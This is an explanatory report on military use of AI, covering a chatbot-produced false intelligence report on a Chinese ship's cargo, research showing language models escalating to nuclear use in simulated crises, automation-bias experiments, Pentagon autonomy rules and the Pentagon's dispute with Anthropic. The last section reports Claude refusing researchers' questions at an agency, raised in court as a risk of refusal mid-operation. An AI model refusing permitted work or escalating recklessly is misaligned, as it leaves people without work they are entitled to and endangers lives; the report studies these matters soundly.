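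By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and one of them said the Pentagon was in "damage control". But an American official said the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed people with no connection to the agencies involved.

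That makes some sense, since the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the outdated entry. But the same concern applies to Central Command, which carried out the attack. The general reportedly submitted a first version of his report to Central Command in April, and it has held the report since. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study.

CNN's sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike to a handful of officers. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not easily learn from those interviews, even though other entries in the database may have been just as old.

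President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence. In July, he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened, but conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. He also suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

In mid-October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress were trying to force its release by law. The Pentagon had apparently still not published it in early December, when American and Iranian forces were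 fighting over the Strait of Hormuz more intensely than at any time since the summer, as The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 279* reports. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described its mistakes within a month.

### The Chinese ship

At Minab, people had made the original mistake years before the site entered Maven. In another incident from the same war, an AI tool apparently produced the false information itself, and people caught it in time. CNN first reported this second incident on 18 September 2026, citing four unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises it in detail.

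In the spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii gave a chatbot public information and secret signals intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

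Officials treated it like any other report. The military "swung into action" with plans to intercept the ship, according to a CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had helped produce it and found that it had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding.

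The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who received a chatbot's answer in a message would probably have asked where it came from. But in the usual format, the answer looked like the judgment of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Senior Israeli commanders also struggled to tell which intelligence came from an algorithm.

Using the same chatbot, an analyst on a ship near the Middle East could have made the same mistake as the one in Hawaii. People had time to stop the operation because a cargo ship is slow and boarding it takes preparation. A missile strike on a list of 1,000 targets leaves fewer chances for a final check of any one target.

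One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Boarding a Chinese ship over a nuclear cargo that didn't exist would have caused a serious crisis, but both governments would have had strong reasons to keep it from becoming a war.

Other outlets relied on CNN's account and added little. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the incident, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one of the government's own. Officials familiar with these systems told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

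## What experiments show about people who receive machine advice

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship rejected a chatbot's wrong answer, but only after others had accepted it and sent aircraft. Incidents like this become public because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Experiments can measure this because researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

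Each piece of advice leads to one of four outcomes:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion, if the person rejects it because it comes from a machine |
| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table leaves out the other form of automation bias, the error of omission, in which people miss something the machine did not flag. Staff who expected the Maven Smart System to warn them about old intelligence on the Minab school may have made this error.

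Most worries about military AI concern people trusting it too much. The usual example of people trusting a machine too little is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More precisely, the system had recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

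The crew clearly overrode correct information, but it's less clear that they did so because the information came from a machine, as the strict definition of algorithm aversion requires. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack. The drone crew in the Uruzgan case also interpreted the evidence to fit a suspicion, and they had no AI advice to accept or reject.

### Friend or enemy: a test in nine countries

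Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to sort pictures of military aircraft into friendly and enemy ones. They lived in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Respondents learned to tell the planes apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features partly or completely hidden. Both time limits were shorter than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each Lavender target, though these respondents had only a picture to judge.

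In eight of the nine conditions, an adviser gave a second opinion after each answer, and the respondent could keep the first answer or change it. These conditions varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right or wrong (2 × 2 × 2). In the ninth, respondents got no advice and could not change their answer.

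Respondents received advice in 80,158 rounds and changed their answer in 23% of them. This understates the advice's influence, because people have little reason to change an answer the adviser has confirmed. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, regardless of the respondent's skill. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46% of those rounds. The true figure is lower if some people switched for other reasons, such as carelessness.

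Switching so often may have been reasonable. On average, respondents got 53% of the practice pictures right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking another opinion, even one that turns out to be random. The switching rate therefore measures how readily people take advice, not how often it misleads them.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected whether they switched their answers after receiving advice. They measured background by combining quiz questions about AI with questions about how familiar people were with it and whether they had used it. People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners'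 overconfidence: people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more careful.

That's plausible, but the curve includes switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions completely correctly. A smaller result supports the theory more directly. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of switches to the algorithm's advice that corrected a mistake, rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

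### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answer changed, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
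| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (estimate) | About 18% | About 8% |
| Right AI advice not followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper also gives a second set of switching rates, 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, which are roughly half of those in the table. This is probably because the switches for each source of advice were divided by all the rounds with advice, from either source. The public's rates for AI advice (12.1%) and human advice (11.1%) add up to 23%, as one would expect from this method. The cadets' two rates add up to 12.6%, close but not equal to the 14% in the table. In both sets, the cadets switched much less often than the public.

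The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the rates among rounds with wrong advice are about twice as high, at 18% and 8%. A separate statistical model in the paper, restricted to those rounds, gives almost the same figures (18.2% and 8.3%).

This difference is real, although it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets. It may understate how well the cadets resisted wrong advice. Such advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably had more right first answers, since they had done much better during practice.

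The figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker, because the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. If the AI was right in half of the rounds, a count of 45% of all rounds would mean that people failed to follow correct advice about nine times in ten, which is a surprisingly high rate. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. But the table can't support their conclusion that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

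Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may have helped the cadets do better, but concede that they can't prove it. Their statistical model gives little support to the idea that AI education helped. AI background had no detectable effect, and cadets still made fewer errors after the model accounted for it and for trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Something else about the cadets may explain the difference. For example, they may have taken the test more seriously, or West Point may admit people who are harder to sway.

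Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the label made little difference to young people in the public sample. This suggests good judgment by the cadets, because trusting a tested system more would usually be sensible in a real headquarters, although in the experiment the advisers described as tested were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets also viewed AI more favourably than the general public did, but were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people.

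None of this shows how officers behave in a war. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes and earned them a bonus of 0.1% of their course points. Nobody would die if they misidentified a plane, and no commander was pressing them for more targets. The public had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task has not changed. The pictures are the same, but people's trust in AI may have changed. The test also could not detect errors of omission.

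### Kill decisions on random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes feel higher by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and by asking them to treat the simulation as if lives depended on it.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but it didn't process the images and disagreed with them at random in half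 of the rounds.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 American adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The fall in accuracy is largely due to how often the students reversed their answers. Someone who is right 72% of the time and reverses 58% of their answers at random ends up right about 46% of the time (0.72 × 0.42 + 0.28 × 0.58). The students did a little better than that because they were more willing to reverse wrong answers.

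When the robot happened to agree, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100. An officer who uses software to confirm a judgment may therefore feel surer without having learned anything. In the experiment, people who reversed a decision about killing to match the robot's advice were no more confident in their new answer than they had been in the old one, and still thought the decision was close to a coin toss.

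A humanlike robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot projected on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the humanlike robot. This finding is relevant to targeting software, which looks much more like the text box.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should test people with relevant expertise. Participants were also never told whether their answers were right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. They rated it as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief, it made sense to defer to it.

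But an officer is in the same position when the software comes without a reliable error rate and strikes take days to assess. This result and the aircraft study, where people switched more often in the harder rounds, both suggest that people rely on advice most when they can't check it.

Participants were less likely to reverse their identification if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies. Bad advice was therefore somewhat more likely to lead them to spare an enemy than to kill a civilian, at least among students and online volunteers who had seen pictures of innocent civilians before they started.

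### Do people defer more to machines than to people?

Experiments that compared a machine adviser with a human giving the same advice usually found only a small difference. This comparison is needed to test whether machines influence people more than human advisers do, as the term "automation bias" suggests. In the West Point study, neither the cadets nor the young people in the public sample switched significantly more often for the algorithm than for the human analyst. In the full nine-country sample, a fully trained human was the most persuasive adviser, though people preferred an algorithm to a human when both were still in training.

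In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on a moral choice. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through a command simulation with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war.

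The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians. Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their choice, and the proportion was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, which meant more deaths in total, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

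Everyone in this study received advice, so it can't show how many cadets would have changed their minds just from being asked again. The human group had only 21 people, so the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the two advisers. Still, cadets reversed a decision about civilian lives twice in one sitting, even though the advice contained no new facts about the war.

If people follow a human analyst about as readily as a machine, the larger difference may be how much advice a machine can give. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said the system could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. If 100 of them were wrong and reviewers accepted 8% of the wrong ones, as the cadets did in the easier rounds, they would approve eight wrong targets an hour. If an analyst made ten recommendations an hour with the same error rate, reviewers would approve a wrong one about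 once every 12 hours.

### The Air Force's planning trials

A course of action is harder to judge than an aircraft identification, which has one right answer, because a plan can fail in many ways and two good officers may disagree about whether it would work. In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), of software that helps with such plans. Companies had about two weeks to build their tools for the second trial, and officials then compared the output with that of military staff working without the tools.

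The second trial's task was to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan. But the general added that not all of its plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

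The Air Force's own article is more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". She also mentions a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and says that one change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90%.

These accounts can both be true. The software could be on par with the staff and still produce plans that didn't work if the staff's plans were also often flawed. Neither account gives the share of the staff's plans that were usable, so readers can't tell how good "on par" was.

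According to Henley, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each solution would need two and a half hours per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, some in ways only a specialist would notice. The staff would also need software to rank the options, and would then depend on its ranking.

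The third trial, in September 2025, involved American, Canadian and British personnel and harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made, a result that made headlines. The people took about 19 minutes and the software took less than one.

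| | Staff without the software | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Second trial, output | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| Second trial, usable plans | No figure | "On par" with people, or not all viable; 70% in one case |
| Third trial, time | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Third trial, usable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare in the scenario, and one was an airman with two years' training. The participants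 also had to remember about 20 pages of new material and use unclassified imitations of their usual systems.

The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could process them. In a war, someone would have to do this again whenever the situation changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model of the planning process, producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

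In the second trial, the software made mistakes about weather and sensors. The simulation in the third trial could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. The third trial, which produced the 97% result, was therefore less likely to expose the kind of error the general had described.

As with the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the published figures mostly concern speed and output. They don't show how many of the software's bad plans the staff caught or how many good ones they rejected, so nobody can fill in the four-cell table for planning. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system, which is reasonable if she then corrected the rest.

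An officer's trust in these tools could become a problem as they improve. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 30 good plans in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, even though about one plan in 33 is bad when a tool is 97% accurate.

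*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, June 2026) describes a two-week experiment that combined several AI tools to speed up the targeting cycle. In another trial in July, military and industry teams were asked to build tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

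### War games played by language models

In another kind of study, the language model makes the decisions itself. Researchers describe a crisis to the model, tell it which country it leads and let it choose from actions ranging from talks to nuclear attack. They then tell it what the other side did, and the next turn begins.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, from early 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a wargame with eight invented countries and five language models. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not behaved more peacefully. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models used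 nuclear weapons in almost every game, although they rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew.

The game does not show that a staff using the same model would start a nuclear war. In the game the model has the authority of a head of state, while on a staff it summarises documents and drafts options that people can reject. The researchers also choose the scenario and the list of actions, and including a nuclear strike on that list may cue the model to the kind of story expected. The model faces no consequences from a strike. A military version would have different instructions and documents, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does.

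Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but individual actions differed and the models could be more aggressive. Because the study compares people with models, it offers only limited evidence about how a staff would respond to a model's advice. To test that, researchers would have to give some teams a model's advice, withhold it from others and compare their decisions.

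The games can still suggest what to look for. A model that never backs down when it plays a president may also leave backing down out of the options it drafts for a general. The general might never notice the missing option. That would be an error of omission of the kind the aircraft experiments couldn't measure.

### What has reduced errors

Few remedies are supported by direct evidence, and most of that evidence comes from outside the armed forces. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance on AI. Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept an answer, for example by imposing a pause before the advice appears or showing it only on request.

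Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments had to commit to an answer before they received any advice. Those who faced the robot could take as long as they liked, yet they still reversed most of their answers when the robot's advice contradicted them. Asking officers to record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation would at least leave evidence of what they first thought, but it probably isn't enough to protect that judgment.

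A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get people to check the output independently. Explanations from the software can backfire if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially for people who know little about AI. So a screen that explains why a building scored highly may help less than one that opens a recent photograph of it. Participants in the random robot experiment could not make an independent check once the symbol had disappeared from the photograph.

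Practice with immediate feedback may help too. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice picture right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to more or less practice, so the difference may reflect skill. The West Point result has the same problem. To find out whether its training reduces automation bias, the academy could test cadets before and after a course on AI and compare them with a similar group that takes the course later.

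## United States rules and the dispute with Anthropic

People in the experiments relied on advice most when they couldn't check it. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy requires realistic tests and controls that operators can understand, which should make checking easier. But the rule is about weapons, so software that recommends targets to an officer mostly falls outside it.

The US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it binds only that department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the CIA, which has been active in drone operations abroad, doesn't have to follow it.

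### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon that then finds the target itself, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a force uses the weapon.

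Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a unit hunting parked trucks usually has time to ask a person. But if the rule sets no minimum for human involvement, it is hard to show that a particular weapon breaks it.

The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. Staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources, and developers must test it against an enemy who takes countermeasures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust, but it sets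 no maximum error rate.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials at two stages, unless it is exempt. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering in the approval. The three officials must then verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will watch for changes that could make it fail. If developers later substantially change the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets, the process starts again.

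Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against very fast or very large attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other unmanned vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment

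The exemptions from the senior review for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment. A weapon that selects and attacks people by itself therefore needs the review unless the deputy defence secretary waives it.

Any of the four officials involved can request a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the review, so these officials would not have to confirm that the weapon met the directive's standards. Other parts of the directive would still require the military to test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and allow for human judgment.

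In a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also told agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The deadline passed in early September, but apparently no revision had been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

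### Two invented systems

Suppose a unit sends a drone to search an area of 25 square kilometres for a certain type of rocket truck, and the drone attacks the first one it recognises. The directive classes the drone as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator watches the video and can call off the attack. Because it is hunting trucks rather than defending a base or a vehicle, it isn't exempt and needs both rounds of senior approval.

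Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't. This rules out the argument, which the manufacturer might make, that the unit had selected the target by naming the type of truck. Just Security describes a harder case in which a commander sends drones against one formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

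If the crew finds and marks a truck on the video, and the drone then only follows that truck, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The autonomous and semi-autonomous versions can use the same hardware, as with the Ukrainian drones that fly the last stretch alone.

The second system is a planning program in an operations centre. It compares satellite images, intercepted calls and old database entries, ranks 300 possible targets a day and proposes a missile for each. The program does not fire weapons, and an officer selects each target by approving or rejecting every recommendation, so the program probably falls under the directive's exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems".

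| | Hunting drone | Planning program |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the individual target | The drone | An officer, from the program's list |
| Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Probably not |
| Senior review | Before development and before use | None |
| Strikes it can contribute to | One per drone | Up to 300 a day |

If 4% of the program's recommendations are wrong, the officer has to catch 12 bad targets a day. The directive doesn't require anyone to measure the error rate, tell the officer what it is or give him enough time to check the recommendations. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the drone, which can destroy one truck, before it is developed and again before it is used.

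The boundary is less clear in practice. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected ones. If a company built the ranking program into a drone's control station, the rules on testing and readable controls would apply to it, though it still wouldn't need senior review. Those rules probably wouldn't apply to the same code on a server in South Carolina. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate military dictionary, so lawyers could also argue over whether it covers planning software with a direct connection to missile launchers.

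Just Security calls for the update to address this kind of software. It cites the company Scale AI, which has described AI systems that plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation. It is unclear where these systems would fit in the current categories.

### The weaker rules for planning software

Officers who use the planning program still have to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting responsible AI into practice, including testing and continuous monitoring.

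The Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets are much weaker than the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, said the tenets were "a memo", not a formal instruction.

The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building. The projects included tools that identify targets and improve tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use.

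Ten projects are too few to estimate what happens in the other 290 or so. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. The evidence on staffing is clearer. The office that helps teach the guidelines received permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

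### The "AI-first" strategy and the targeting manual

In January 2026 the Pentagon set a goal of becoming an "AI-first" force in every part of its work. Its strategy calls for redesigning military workflows and operational concepts around current AI, according to Military Times. Speed was already a goal in its 2023 strategy, which called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains".

Redesigning a staff's work around what a program can do is a bigger change than adding the program to an existing routine, which can leave every check in place. The staff has to decide which human steps are still worth keeping. A redesign could eliminate a lot of pointless copying between systems, but it could also remove slow checks that seem useless until an old database entry turns out to be wrong, as in Minab.

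Targeting doctrine determines who may approve a strike, and the strategy's goal doesn't change that. The 2018 manual's duties to validate, approve and positively identify a target before firing apply whether the target came from an informant or an algorithm. The manual specifies what reviewers must establish, but the command decides how long they spend on it.

The Joint Chiefs have since revised the manual twice, in September 2024 and April 2026, but have not released either version to the public. Bloomberg reviewed the latest one, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person starts the action. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

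The same document calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report.

When asked about the revision, the Pentagon said that it keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This reply is compatible with the new chapter, which is about the future, because it describes current practice. But as Horowitz noted, American policy contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could change that practice without violating Directive 3000.09.

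Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo set the first deadlines two months after his proposal.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

While the Pentagon was rewriting its rules, it was in a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over contractual limits on AI. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's July 2025 contract at $200 million. According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

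In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The change would remove both restrictions and leave the law as the only limit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th. The deadline expired the day before the war on Iran began.

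Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. Companies that work for the Pentagon also had to stop using Claude in that work.

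CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. It doesn't give the terms, so it is unclear from its account whether any of them kept limits like Anthropic's. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would not let this happen again.

### Two laws and two rulings

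Hegseth used two laws at once: part of Title 10, the body of law on the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
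| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Position in late November | Ruling in effect | Request for a rehearing undecided |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. She saw no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

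The appeals court in Washington didn't dispute this. The law firm Steptoe's client summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear points in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The judges accepted the fear that a model refusing to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths.

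Some of this evidence is weaker than it first seems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Many software suppliers could be a risk by that standard. Still, a software refusal in the middle of an operation is a real problem for the unit involved, even if the company fixes it the following week.

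Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority, arguing that the government can't use this law to blacklist a company for openly enforcing limits on its product, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon needs only one valid designation, so it can keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using the model in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

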